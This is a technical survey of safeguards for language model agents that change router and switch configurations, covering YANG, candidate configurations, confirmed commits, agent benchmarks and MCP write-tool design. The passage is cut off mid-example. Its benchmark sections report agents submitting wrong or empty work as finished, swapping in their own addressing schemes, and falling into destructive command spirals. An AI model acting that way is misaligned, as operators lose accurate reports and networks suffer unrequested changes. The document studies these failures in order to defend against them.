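# Safe write access for language model agents to the configuration of infrastructure devices

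## Device configuration and what it means to let an agent write it

A computer network runs on devices that pass traffic along. Routers choose the path that data takes between networks, switches connect the machines within one network, and firewalls block traffic that breaks a set of rules. Each device's configuration is the group of settings that determines which addresses it holds, which neighbours it exchanges routes with and what traffic it lets through. Engineers change these settings by hand or with scripts, and they have begun to try language model agents for the same work. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step, carries them out through software and reads the results.

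With an agent, an engineer can state a goal in plain English and leave the commands to the agent, but one wrong line can cut off thousands of users. In *NetConfArena*, a benchmark that gives agents configuration tasks on emulated routers, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) judge that few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly. Most of the safeguards that might persuade them predate language models and were designed for human operators and scripts.

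### What a configuration contains

*Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) defines configuration data as the writable data that takes a device from its initial default state to its current one. It distinguishes this from state data, such as traffic counters and link status, which a client can only read. A device's running configuration is the one it is currently using. Some devices also have a separate startup configuration, which they load when they boot.

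On a router with a Cisco-style command line, a small piece of the running configuration looks like this:

```
interface Ethernet0/1
 ip address 192.0.2.1 255.255.255.0
 ip mtu 1400
router ospf 1
 network 192.0.2.0 0.0.0.255 area 0
```

The interface lines adapt an example in *Troubleshooting OSPF Adjacencies*, a training page for network engineers. They select one port, give it an address and set its maximum transmission unit (MTU), the size in bytes of the largest packet that the port will carry without splitting it. The last two lines turn on OSPF for ports whose addresses fall in the given range. OSPF is a protocol that routers use to exchange information about which networks they can reach. A production router may hold thousands of lines like these.

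Every line in the fragment is legal, but whether OSPF works on this link depends on the neighbouring router. Cisco explains in a technical note that two routers on a link exchange their MTU values when they set up an OSPF relationship, and that a router rejects the other's packet if the value in it is larger than its own port can accept. If the neighbour has an MTU of 1500, an engineer who inspected either router alone would find nothing wrong, but this router would reject the neighbour's packets. The two would then never finish exchanging their route databases, and traffic that needed the link would take another path or not get through.

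Larger tasks increase this dependence. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the operator's intent takes three short statements about which of four routers should reach which addresses, and by what path. To satisfy it, the agent has to write access lists that match the right addresses and attach them to rules that lengthen the distances in routing updates. It must also choose the router, port and direction of travel for each rule. A mistake in any of these choices changes where the traffic goes.

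### Commands and structured data

The fragment above is written for people. An engineer types it at the device's command line, and the device returns text, including any error messages. Many older automation scripts work the same way, sending the commands an engineer would type and reading the text that comes back. Netconf Central's *Network Configuration Protocol*, an unofficial guide, presents NETCONF as the replacement for such scripts, arguing that an interface that also serves humans is more complex and less predictable for software.

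The alternative is a structured interface, where each setting has a fixed name, place and type. YANG is the language in which engineers define that structure. Bjorklund (2016), in *The YANG 1.1 Data Modeling Language*, describes the data as a tree: each node has a name and either a value or a set of child nodes. Here is the MTU setting as a command, and then as a YANG-modelled value in XML (shortened):

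```
interface Ethernet0/1
 ip mtu 1400
```

```
<interface>
  <name>Ethernet0/1</name>
  <ipv4>
    <mtu>1400</mtu>
  </ipv4>
</interface>
```

The two forms mean the same thing, but software can check the XML against a published definition. *A YANG Data Model for IP Management* (Bjorklund, 2018) defines the IPv4 MTU as a 16-bit whole number of at least 68, so both 60 and the word "large" fail the check. YANG can also express conditions between settings. An example in *A YANG Data Model for Interface Management* (Bjorklund, 2018) requires every port in a bundle to be an Ethernet port.

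These conditions only relate nodes within one device's tree, so they do not catch the mismatch described above. The value 1400 passes regardless of the value on the router at the other end of the cable. Structured data mainly removes errors of form, such as the one the agent in the worked example made on the command line when it entered a routing command while the router was still in the mode for editing access lists. The router refused that command.

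Three protocols carry YANG-modelled data to and from devices:

- NETCONF is a protocol of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many internet standards, in which a client sends operations in XML to a device over a secure session.
- RESTCONF offers YANG-modelled data through ordinary web requests; an example in Cisco DevNet's *ietf-ip* reads a router's IP settings with a single HTTP request for JSON.
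- gNMI, the gRPC Network Management Interface, comes from the OpenConfig group of network operators and uses Google's gRPC framework to read settings, write them and stream measurements.

YANG depends on none of the three. IETF's *YANG 2.0* (2026), a draft of the language's next version, places encodings and protocols outside the language.

### From a tool call to a write

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into actions and enforces limits on them. It offers each action as a tool, a function the agent may call. NetConfArena offers five tools: read the running configuration, apply configuration commands, run a diagnostic command, wait, and submit the finished work.

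To change a configuration in that benchmark, the model produces a line that names the tool `apply_config` and lists the commands to enter on one or more routers. The harness parses the line, opens configuration mode on each router, enters the commands and leaves configuration mode. It then returns the router's response to each command as text, which the model can use to choose its next action. The call changes the running configuration without any check or approval, which is harmless in an emulator. On a live network, the harness is the obvious place for a gate, meaning a check outside the model that a change must pass before it can proceed.

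A large operator may use more than one agent in the chain. Ma and Wu (2026) describe this arrangement in *Rethinking YANG-based Service and Network Management in the Era of Agentic AI*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. One agent translates the operator's request into a model of the service, asks the user to confirm the parameters and breaks the result down into network settings. A second agent converts those settings into operations on particular devices, and a controller delivers the operations over NETCONF or RESTCONF. These translations can lose part of the request. For example, an operator may ask for a new service on the condition that existing ones are not disturbed, but YANG describes data and is not well suited to expressing such conditions. Ma and Wu expect agents to drop such requirements when they fit the request to the model.

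Software has written router configurations for a long time, and Enns and colleagues already assumed that a NETCONF client could be a script. Given the same inputs and the same network, a fixed script issues the same commands every time, so an engineer can read it, test it once and rely on that test afterwards. Agents, by contrast, are what Ma and Wu call non-deterministic. An agent may produce different outputs from identical input because the model is probabilistic, the history in its context has changed or its reasoning does not repeat. In their chain, this variation can enter at both translations. A successful trial is therefore much weaker evidence for the agent's next configuration than for the one the trial produced.

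Ma and Wu assert this variation but do not measure it. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested eight combinations of model and reasoning mode on five variants of each of 96 tasks. The variants of a task had the same objective but differed in details such as addresses and port names. Differences between variants of one task accounted for between 33.0% and 85.7% of the variance in scores, depending on the combination, with a median of 56.7%. Each combination attempted each variant only once, so the figures mix the effect of the new details with the model's own variation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The results suggest that success on one job is a poor guide to success on the next job of the same kind, but they cannot show how often an agent answers exactly the same request in two different ways.

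Many command sequences lead to the same network behaviour, so Liu and colleagues score an agent by running diagnostic commands on the finished network. They also compare the agent's configuration text with a reference, but only as a contrast. Safeguards are likewise more useful when they test what a change does, because a safeguard that accepted only a known-good text would refuse many sound changes.

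### Why a small edit can do large damage

The worked example in NetConfArena succeeds after 19 turns but includes a near miss. The agent had placed a rule on a router called Core to lengthen one path for one set of addresses. It then added a rule for a different set, on the same port and in the same direction. Core replaced the earlier rule with the new one, without an error or warning. A second router, Aria, lost its route to addresses it was supposed to reach, even though the agent had sent it no command in that step. The router that the agent meant to block could still reach those addresses by another path.

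The fault also did not show immediately. The agent waited 30 seconds for the routers to pass along the new distances, checked the routing tables, and discovered that the rule was missing only when it reread Core's configuration, four turns after the write. A test in the first second might have found the old routes still in place and passed.

Other problems take far longer to appear. Routers compare MTU values when they set up an OSPF relationship, so a bad MTU on a link already in service can probably go unnoticed until something restarts the relationship. On a device with a separate startup configuration, a correct change is lost at the next reboot if nobody saves it there. By then the agent's session may be long over, and an engineer has to trace the outage to an edit made weeks earlier.

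The worst case is an edit that cuts off the access needed to reverse it. Engineers and agents often reach a device through the same network that the device serves. The YANG model for interfaces has a true-or-false setting called `enabled`; the usual command-line equivalent of false is `shutdown`. False is a valid value, but if an agent sets it on the port that carries its own session, the port goes down and the command to bring it back up cannot arrive. A new firewall rule or a deleted route can have the same result. Recovery then needs either a timer on the device that automatically reverses the change or out-of-band access, which is a path to the device that does not depend on the affected network.

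### The life of one change

There are harmful changes that no device can detect. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes recommendations that have valid syntax but rest on outdated measurements, affect the wrong service or ignore a maintenance window. This Internet-Draft places a check against the YANG model, a permissions check and a human review between the agent's recommendation and its execution. The NETCONF standard's appendix on configuring multiple devices begins with the steps for each individual device, which are to lock and save the existing configuration, then load, validate and test the new one, and finally make the change permanent. Together, the two documents give the following order.

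1. Propose: the agent turns a request into a specific change and submits it through a tool.
2. Prepare: the harness loads the change into a candidate configuration, a separate copy that leaves the device's behaviour alone.
3. Check: gates test the candidate's syntax, the agent's permissions and the network's invariants, the properties that must hold before and after every change.
4. Approve: a person or a fixed policy examines the diff, the list of exact differences between the two configurations, and accepts or refuses it.
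5. Commit: the device makes the candidate its running configuration and, in a confirmed commit, starts a timer that will undo the change.
6. Confirm: once tests on the live network succeed, a second commit stops the timer and the change stays.
7. Recover: if a test fails or no confirmation arrives, a rollback restores an earlier configuration.

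## The configuration errors that language model agents make

How much each of these steps matters depends on the mistakes agents make. NetConfArena probably gives the most detailed account of these mistakes so far, because it records every action an agent takes as well as the result.

### How NetConfArena tests an agent

Liu and colleagues run each task on a small network of emulated routers in GNS3, a program that runs vendors' router software on an ordinary computer. The agent receives the operator's intent and a description of the topology. It has 20 turns, with one action per turn, to inspect, configure and check the routers using the five tools. It should submit when it judges the work is done.

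The agent never sees the diagnostic tests, which check the router's output against fixed conditions. In one task, one of two links to a neighbouring network must be preferred for outbound traffic. A test lists the routes a router knows and passes only if the best one leads towards the preferred link.

The tasks come from vendor manuals, public tutorials and community lab exercises. A language model converted this material into task descriptions and tests, human reviewers sent back errors for revision, and scripts confirmed on the emulator that a reference configuration passed the tests. Of the 96 templates, 41 concern BGP, the protocol with which separately run networks exchange routes, and 31 concern MPLS, which forwards packets by short labels instead of addresses. Each template has five variants, which makes 480 tasks. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning at length before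 it acts. Four models attempted every task once with thinking mode on and once with it off, for 3,840 runs in total.

### Pass rates and test scores

| Model | Thinking | Average test score | Pass rate | Rejected actions | Ran out of turns | Submitted wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 45.5% | 83.3% | 12.1% |
| qwen3-8B | on | 0.457 | 9.4% | 31.7% | 44.6% | 46.0% |
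| qwen3-32B | off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 9.0% | 47.3% | 37.3% |
| qwen3-32B | on | 0.728 | 42.1% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 40.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 2.7% | 35.0% | 14.8% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | on | 0.933 | 79.4% | 3.8% | 24.6% | 7.9% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | on | 0.862 | 73.8% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 9.8% |

The test score is higher than the pass rate in every row because it gives partial credit. A run that satisfies nine tests out of ten scores 0.9 but counts as a failure in the pass rate. The best setting, deepseek-v4-pro without thinking, averaged 0.961 while failing 14.8% of its tasks, so its failed runs still satisfied about 74% of their tests on average. The pass rate is the figure for an operator to use, because a change that mostly works may be harder to recognize as a failure than one that does nothing, and the missing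 part could be what keeps a customer connected.

Resemblance to a correct configuration is also a poor guide. Liu and colleagues measure resemblance with an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's changes that appear in the reference with the share of the reference that the agent reproduced. The weakest setting scored 0.508 but passed 4.6% of its tasks. A reviewer who skims a diff for familiar-looking lines could also be misled.

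The share of rejected actions falls from 45.5% for a small model to 2.0% for the strongest, which still fails about one task in seven. Most of the strongest model's errors are therefore probably in commands that the router accepts. As models improve, syntax checks will catch fewer errors, and finding errors will depend more on checking what each change does.

An agent's report that it has finished is more reliable in some settings than in others. In the best setting, about 4% of submissions were wrong. For qwen3-32B with thinking, just over half of the submissions made after a configuration attempt were wrong. In 12.1% of all runs in the best setting, the agent ran out of turns without submitting, even though the network already passed every test. These runs count as passes, so the pass rate was 85.2% although only 73.1% of runs ended in a correct submission.

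### Why thinking hurt the best model

Thinking lowered deepseek-v4-pro's average test score from 0.961 to 0.862 and its pass rate from 85.2% to 73.8%, but it raised the scores of the other three models.

Much of the drop seems to come from a mismatch between the model's output and the harness, which accepts only one action per turn. With thinking on, the model sometimes wrote several. The harness returned an error, and the model then submitted the task instead of sending the actions one at a time. The share of runs submitted without any attempt to configure the network rose from zero to 7.9%. Submissions of wrong work also rose, from 3.3% to 9.8%, so the malformed turns do not explain the whole drop.

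A few lines of ordinary code might have prevented the empty submissions, which were not caused by a lack of routing knowledge. A harness could refuse to close a task while the configuration is unchanged, or run the first action in a malformed turn and ask for the rest again. The result also means that operators should retest an agent after changing its model's reasoning setting, even if the model itself stays the same.

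### Four kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues read failed runs and sorted them into four types. They give examples of each type but no counts, so it is unclear how often a safeguard would have to handle each one.

Some agents lack the knowledge a task needs. One had to summarise several routes into a single entry in RIP, an older and simpler routing protocol than OSPF. RIP has a command for this, which belongs on the port. The agent instead used a workaround from BGP and OSPF, creating a static route that discards traffic and feeding that route into RIP. The summary never appeared where the tests looked for it, and the additional changes disturbed other RIP settings that the task required. A test that looked for the summary route would have stopped this error, but a check of each line's form would not, because the commands exist and work as intended.

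In other runs the agent hesitates. One agent setting up BGP sessions between networks kept requesting the session summary and the list of advertised routes, and ran out of turns before it had set up every session and advertised every route. Checking is generally a good habit, and it made up 52% to 59% of actions in the DeepSeek settings (excluding configuration reads and submissions), but here the agent made no further changes in response to the results. The changes it had already made were in force, so a production network would be left with a partial change that nobody was working to complete.

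An agent can also abandon a task prematurely. In one run of a task about BGP peer groups, which apply shared configuration to several neighbours, the harness could not parse the agent's first turn, and in the second the agent submitted without having configured anything. Agents running under other settings got full marks on the same task. Such a run leaves the network no worse off, but a ticketing system that relied on the submission would record the job as complete.

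The fourth type, which Liu and colleagues call specification deviation, may be the most dangerous on a live network. The agent was asked to build a VPLS, a service that makes distant sites behave as if they shared one local network. The task specified link addresses beginning with 192.168, and the agent replaced them with its own scheme beginning with 10. The configuration was reasonable in itself, but it failed the tests, which checked for the specified addresses. On a production network, firewall rules, monitoring systems and neighbouring routers would also depend on those addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on configuration patterns from their training data. Specification deviation is also the easiest of the four errors to block with a simple rule. The harness can keep a list of the values the operator specified and refuse any proposed change that overwrites one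 of them.

### Ten changes in a row

A pass rate of 85% may sound close to usable. Suppose, though, that an agent has to make ten changes, gets each one right with a probability of 0.85, and succeeds or fails at each independently of the others. The probability that all ten succeed is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197

or about 20%. An average series of ten would contain 1.5 faulty changes. For nine series in ten to be free of faults, the agent would need to get about 99% of individual changes right.

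Assuming independence could make the chance of a clean series look too high or too low. Failures cluster by type of task. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, differences between protocol subcategories and between templates together account for a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores. Ten changes of the same kind will therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that all ten succeed. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds at 85% of job types and always fails at the rest, ten jobs of one randomly chosen type would all succeed 85% of the time.

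Changes to one network can also interfere with each other. Every run in NetConfArena starts from a fresh copy of the task's network, but changes to a live network accumulate, and a later one can break something that an earlier one fixed. The displaced rule in the RIP example is a small case of this within a single task. Such interference would push the figure below 20%, but the benchmark doesn't measure how far.

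The calculation also assumes that nobody catches a faulty change. If gates stopped nine in ten faulty changes (a figure invented for illustration), only 1.5% of all changes would be both faulty and applied, and a series of ten would have an 86% chance of containing no such change, even without a better model.

### What the 85.2% leaves out

The tests can miss harm. They check for unwanted behaviour only where the operator's intent explicitly prohibits it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent could leak routes to the wrong neighbour or cut off addresses outside the task and still pass. The share of changes that were both correct and harmless may therefore be lower than 85.2%. The tests also check only the final state, so they would not penalise an agent that took down a link for a minute and then restored it.

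The choice of models biases the figure the other way. The benchmark covers two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-V4 models, but none of the strongest 2026 models. Those would probably pass more of these tasks, but nobody has published how many more.

Other limits make the tasks easier than real work. The topologies are small, each task is a controlled exercise, and Liu and colleagues leave out mixed-vendor networks and rollback procedures. Without rollback procedures in the tasks, the results cannot show whether an agent that has made things worse would notice and restore the earlier configuration, or keep adding commands to try to fix the problem.

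### Other benchmarks and newer models

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that generates new tasks on demand in data-centre planning, routing repair and the repair of network policies in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It scores safety separately from correctness, and in tasks with several turns it checks safety after every step. An agent that ends in the right state but breaks a working connection on the way counts as correct but unsafe. In one recorded failure, an agent assigned wrong addresses and cut existing connectivity.

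Agents using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B averaged between 13% and 38% on large, realistic sets of tasks, though the age of these models makes the scores mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues' finding about sample size is still relevant. Two agents had similar safety rates over 150 Kubernetes tasks, but one was noticeably less safe over 2,000. An operator's trial of a few dozen changes could easily miss a difference of that size. Liu and colleagues argue that their own tasks test configuration skill better than NetArena's routing tasks, which use a single router and ordinary Linux commands.

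NetConfBench is closer to NetConfArena and shares several of its authors. The Internet-Draft *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies four tools and forty tasks in routing, traffic priorities and security, scored mainly by behavioural tests. It reports no model results. The write tool applies commands directly to the device, as NetConfArena's does, although the draft recommends human approval for high-impact writes.

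*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), a much smaller benchmark, tested a more recent model, GPT-5, and three others on five tasks on routers running FRRouting, an open-source routing package. Each run was limited to 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 did best, succeeding in 24.0% of runs. The gap between 24.0% and 85.2% does not measure the difference between the models, because the tasks, tools and scoring also differ. It does show that a pass rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the pass rate on another. The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size, since 25 repetitions of five tasks would give 125 runs per model, but it reports 75.

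Twabi and colleagues count a run as a "meltdown" if it shows one of five patterns, such as the same command four times in a row or at least three destructive commands among any five. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, at 38.7% of runs, mainly because of destructive spirals under complex configurations. The weaker models often gave up before they could do much damage. A more capable agent may therefore need tighter limits on destructive commands, because it keeps trying for longer.

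Twabi and colleagues also score what happens when the agent's commands run a second time. Their example is a sequence that first makes every port passive, so that OSPF stops looking for neighbours there, and then reactivates one. This works on an unconfigured router, but repeating it on a router already in service briefly makes the active port passive and may interrupt its relationship with the neighbour. Such repeats are a practical risk because an agent that never receives the reply to a tool call may well send the same commands again.

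Agents still make errors of meaning when they write configurations as structured data. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), GPT-4o wrote YANG-based configurations for a small data-centre network. At best, 30 of 39 (76.92%) were correct, with software checking the syntax and people judging whether the result matched the request. *RoutingBench* (2026) tests newer models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on networks of up to 50,000 routers, but it measures how well they analyse the effects of routing changes, not how well they write them.

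### Candidates and confirmed commits remain unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured how agents perform when they use a candidate configuration or a confirmed commit. The benchmarks above mostly let the agent write directly to the running configuration or evaluate the text it produces.

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) held the model and the task fixed and changed only the interface. They compared an agent that had a raw command shell with one that sent typed requests for services. Software outside the model applied each typed request as a transaction, tested the result and rolled back on failure. On a task with five changes to a live customer network of 25 sites, the shell agent failed all six runs and the agent with typed requests completed all six. Their scheme places NETCONF with candidate configurations and confirmed commits between these two interfaces,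 but they did not test it because they found no mature open-source tool that would give a fair measurement on their test network.

Bracciale and colleagues' pilot used one unnamed model. The typed format, the transaction and the engineering behind the interface all changed together, so they cannot attribute the success to rollback in particular. No run damaged another customer's service at any level, which they attribute partly to the network's strict separation of customers. Their largest group had 20 runs, and by their rule of thumb, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

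The state of a system may change between the time an agent reads it and the time it writes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that restart jobs, publish data snapshots and change access rights. A guard can refuse any write if the version number has changed since the agent read the state, but it will then also refuse writes after harmless updates. The study does not cover network devices, but the same problem can arise when two engineers and an agent share a router.

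NetConfArena's figures suggest what to measure in a trial of confirmed commits. If the agent's submission had served as the confirming commit, and each device had undone the changes when a timer expired without one, the best setting would have lost the faulty changes in runs that never reached a submission. It would also have lost correct work in the 12.1% of runs where the agent succeeded without submitting, and the errors in the 3.3% of runs that ended in a wrong submission would have become permanent.

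## The tools through which an agent reaches a device

Bracciale and colleagues' pilot suggests that the same model can perform much better or worse depending on its tools and the software behind them. A write tool determines which decisions the model makes and which are left to ordinary code. From most to least freedom, the agent can send free-form command text, submit a structured edit that software checks against a YANG model, or fill in the arguments of a narrow task.

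### One request through three tools

A VLAN, or virtual local area network, lets one switch carry several separate networks, each with its own number. Suppose an operator asks an agent to create VLAN 120 for security cameras and allow it on ports Ethernet1/1 and Ethernet1/2 of switch sw7. Both ports already carry VLANs 10 and 20, and engineers manage the switch over VLAN 10.

With free command text, the model writes everything that follows the login. On a Cisco-style switch, the call might be:

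```
{"device": "sw7",
 "commands": [
   "vlan 120",
   "name cameras",
   "interface Ethernet1/1",
   "switchport trunk allowed vlan add 120",
   "interface Ethernet1/2",
   "switchport trunk allowed vlan add 120"]}
```

The word `add` is easy to leave out. Without it, the switch accepts the command and replaces each port's list of permitted VLANs with VLAN 120 alone. The ports then stop carrying VLAN 10, and the agent may lose its path to the switch.

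For structured edits, Zeng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management*, an Internet-Draft from Huawei, propose a tool that takes a path into the YANG tree and a value. The camera request needs three such edits. This is the one for the first port, with the path shortened:

```
{"target": "candidate",
 "edit": [{
   "path": "/interfaces/interface[name='Ethernet1/1']/ethernet/switched-vlan/config",
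   "value": {"trunk-vlans": [120]}}]}
```

Software can now reject a misspelled setting, or VLAN 4095, which is one above the maximum. VLANs 10 and 20 stay in the list if the tool always merges new values into it, but a tool that lets the model replace the whole block allows the original error again.

A task tool asks for much less:

```
{"device": "sw7", "vlan_id": 120, "name": "cameras",
 "ports": ["Ethernet1/1", "Ethernet1/2"]}
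```

The tool's code creates VLAN 120, adds it to each port's VLAN list and writes the result in the switch's format. The model doesn't write the command, so it cannot omit `add`.

| | Free command text | Structured edit | Task tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplies | Every command, in the right order and dialect | Paths, values and sometimes the operation | Switch, VLAN number, name and ports |
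| Software fixes | Login and delivery | Setting names, types, ranges and conditions within one device | The whole edit, once it has the arguments |
| Errors ruled out | Almost none | Unknown settings, out-of-range values, wrong command mode | Also unrelated edits and accidental removal of other VLANs |
| Errors left | Any command that the switch accepts | Wrong port, missing edit, valid but harmful value | Wrong port or number, wrong choice of tool, bugs in the code |

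If the cameras are really plugged into Ethernet1/3, all three tools will make the wrong change. A bug in a task tool affects every call, but engineers can find it by ordinary testing and fix it once.

### Free command text in practice

*Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a tool that takes a list of device addresses and a list of commands. The sample code sends the commands to each device in turn and then returns `"success": True`, whatever the devices replied. It does not handle a device that fails to answer, so if the third connection fails, the first two devices keep the change and the agent may never receive their results. For one vendor, the commands end with `write memory`, which saves the new configuration for the next boot, so a restart would not undo a mistake.

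In the same example, the tool requires an argument called `commands`, but the model's sample call names it `command`. Typed arguments would catch this mistake if the server checked calls against its own tool definition and refused those that didn't match.

At least one equipment maker already gives language models write access to its devices. Juniper's *junos-mcp-server* connects models to devices that run Junos, the company's operating system, and can load and commit a configuration the model wrote. Juniper tells users to review every configuration and to allow the tool to run only if the configuration is correct. Its documentation also has sections on guardrails for commits and for operational commands.

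A third-party listing on skills.sh describes a Junos server with a tool called `load_and_commit_config`, which takes configuration text and applies it in the same call. The server has a blocklist for commands such as those that reboot or halt the router, but blocking them would not stop an ordinary-looking configuration line that removes a VLAN.

Some independent developers have chosen more cautious defaults. One Junos server on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, returns the diff without committing anything unless the caller turns off dry-run mode. Another server on Glama uses a confirmed commit with a default limit of five minutes, and confirms only after reconnecting to the device in a new session. Its developer points out that the model still writes the configuration lines, so the protection comes from the diff and the timer.

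### YANG as seen by a language model

To make a structured edit, the model has to write in a format built for other software. Ma and Wu note that YANG data in XML or JSON repeats a lot of structure, which takes up space in the model's context and makes each call more expensive. Binary encodings are shorter, but a model that works on text cannot read them, so Ma and Wu suggest a more compact text format.

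Incorrect output is a bigger problem. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, GPT-4o attempted 13 requests from a survey of network operators three times each. It got 30 of the 39 configurations right, but only with a repair loop. Whenever an edit for SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, failed the syntax check, the model received the faulty edit, the error message and the relevant YANG definitions, and tried again.

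Only a third of the outputs were usable without this loop. The model used it to repair 87.5% of the invalid edits within five rounds. An average request took about 86 seconds.

The published percentages are slightly inconsistent. If a third of 39 outputs had valid syntax, 26 did not, and 87.5% of 26 is not a whole number. The 87.5% figure does fit 21 repairs out of 24, and 24 of 39 matches the paper's statement that over 61% of attempts needed a correction. On that reading, 36 edits eventually passed the check, and six of them were still wrong. The remaining errors were generally inconsistent addresses, devices the model had left out and missing rules to block traffic, all of which a YANG check can accept.

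The model's accuracy also depended on the form in which it read the network's current state. Without that information, it got every request wrong. It got 18 of 39 right with extracts from the raw configuration files, and 30 with a plain-language description of the same extracts. The sample is small and the model is old, so the exact gain may not carry over. But the result suggests that how well an agent uses a write tool depends heavily on the read tools that accompany it.

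An example in the paper illustrates a risk in the repair loop. The model assigned an address to port Ethernet4, and the checker reported that the address needed a matching entry in the list of ports. The model then added an entry for Ethernet176, and the checker reported success. This is probably a mistake in the paper, because an entry for Ethernet176 would not satisfy the condition for Ethernet4. Still, a model that works only from a checker's errors could add settings that nobody requested until the errors stop.

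### The case for narrow tools

Ma and Wu favour wrapping YANG operations in tools with structured parameters because they consider agents prone to hallucination when writing raw YANG data. They present this as a partial remedy for variation in the model's output. Identical arguments can then produce the same edit every time, although the model may still choose different arguments. Their draft reports no measurements. The closest evidence is the small pilot by Bracciale and colleagues, and its results are consistent with Ma and Wu's recommendation.

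The drawback of narrow tools is that someone has to write and maintain one for each kind of change, and operators will eventually request changes that none of them covers. Adding a free-text tool for these exceptions would undo much of the benefit, because the agent could use it whenever a narrow tool rejected a call. It is safer to write task tools for frequent changes and handle the rest through structured edits to a candidate configuration, with closer review.

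### How MCP carries a call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to offer any of these tools to a model. A server publishes each tool's name, description and input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. A client in the harness fetches this list and shows it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, then passes the result back to the model.

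Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, distinguishes two kinds of error. A call to an unknown tool or a malformed request is a protocol error, which the client may show to the model. The server reports a bad value, such as a date in the wrong format, in an ordinary tool result marked as an error, and the client should show that result to the model so it can correct the value.

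The July revision also made MCP stateless, so no session connects a request to earlier ones. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, if a response stream breaks, the request in progress is now lost and the client must send it again under a new request number. A switch may already have applied the first request, and the server cannot use the number to identify the second as a repeat.

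Servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these labels stresses that they are hints and enforce nothing, so a server could label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. If a tool has no label, a client should assume that it is destructive and unsafe to repeat.

### Checking Huawei's list of gaps

*Gap Analysis of Network Configuration Protocols in LLM-Driven Intent-Based Networking* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that MCP lacks several things that device changes need. Four of its claims directly concern write tools, and the current MCP specification supports some of these claims better than others.

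The first claim is still true of the protocol itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no staged transaction, with separate steps to prepare, validate, commit and roll back a change. However, MCP now advises servers to keep state between calls by returning a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls, and mentions database transactions as one use. A server's developer can therefore build a staged change out of ordinary tools, but MCP treats the handle as just another string.

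Zeng and colleagues are also right that replies have no standard field for a rollback point or a commit identifier. A developer can define such fields in one tool's output schema, and the server must then return results that match it. Another vendor's server may name them differently, so a harness that works with both needs code for each.

An MCP server may now offer different tools to callers with different authorisation, but MCP still has no mechanism for linking a tool to the parts of the YANG tree that a caller may change.

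The June 2025 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already had optional progress notifications when Zeng and colleagues claimed that MCP could not report progress, and the current Model Context Protocol page on progress keeps them. A server could use one to report that routes are still settling, but it does not have to send any. For longer work, the Model Context Protocol Tasks extension lets a server return a task identifier at once, so that the client can ask for the result later. The client can also request cancellation, but the server does not have to stop, so an agent that cancels a configuration change must still check what happened on the device.

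### Extensions for network equipment

In their companion draft on extensions, Zeng and colleagues propose that each device advertise what it supports before a client tries to change it. The example device lists running, candidate and operational datastores, the last of which holds read-only state. It also advertises support for rollback, with a timeout of 300 seconds, and a limit of 1,000 items per bulk edit. A client that knows the limit can split a larger change into parts. This is safe if the parts accumulate in the candidate datastore, but if the client writes them directly to the running datastore, the network would act on an unfinished change.

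The draft defines separate tools for editing the candidate configuration, committing it and rolling back. In its worked example, a controller adds an interface to the candidate, starts a confirmed commit with a 120-second limit, checks connectivity and confirms. The edit returns an identifier, but neither commit call includes it, so nothing in those calls ties the confirmation to the edit the controller tested.

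Two other choices in the draft could cause trouble for agents. If a device supports only a command line, the controller falls back to free command text and drops the YANG checks without anyone deciding that it should. The draft also specifies a protocol error for an out-of-range VLAN number. The error message usefully includes the value, the limit and the path, but MCP does not require clients to show protocol errors to the model.

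The proposal doesn't fit the current version of MCP. It puts the device's capabilities in the reply to an opening handshake that is no longer part of the protocol, and its error codes fall in a range now reserved for MCP's own use. Both Huawei drafts of November 2025 expired on 6 May 2026. In their July 2026 draft, Yang and colleagues suggest a lighter approach, in which tools carry metadata on rollback support, operational risk and the need for human approval. That draft and the one by Ma and Wu are valid until 7 January 2027. All four drafts are individual proposals, not IETF standards.

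### Rules for a write tool

A developer can build a safer write tool without waiting for a standard. The most important step is to separate proposing from committing. For the camera request, a `propose_vlan` tool would take the typed arguments, prepare the change and return something like this:

```
{"change_id": "chg_7f3a",
 "device_changed": false,
 "diff": ["+ vlan 120 name cameras",
          "+ Ethernet1/1 trunk-vlans 120",
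          "+ Ethernet1/2 trunk-vlans 120"],
 "expires_in_seconds": 900}
```

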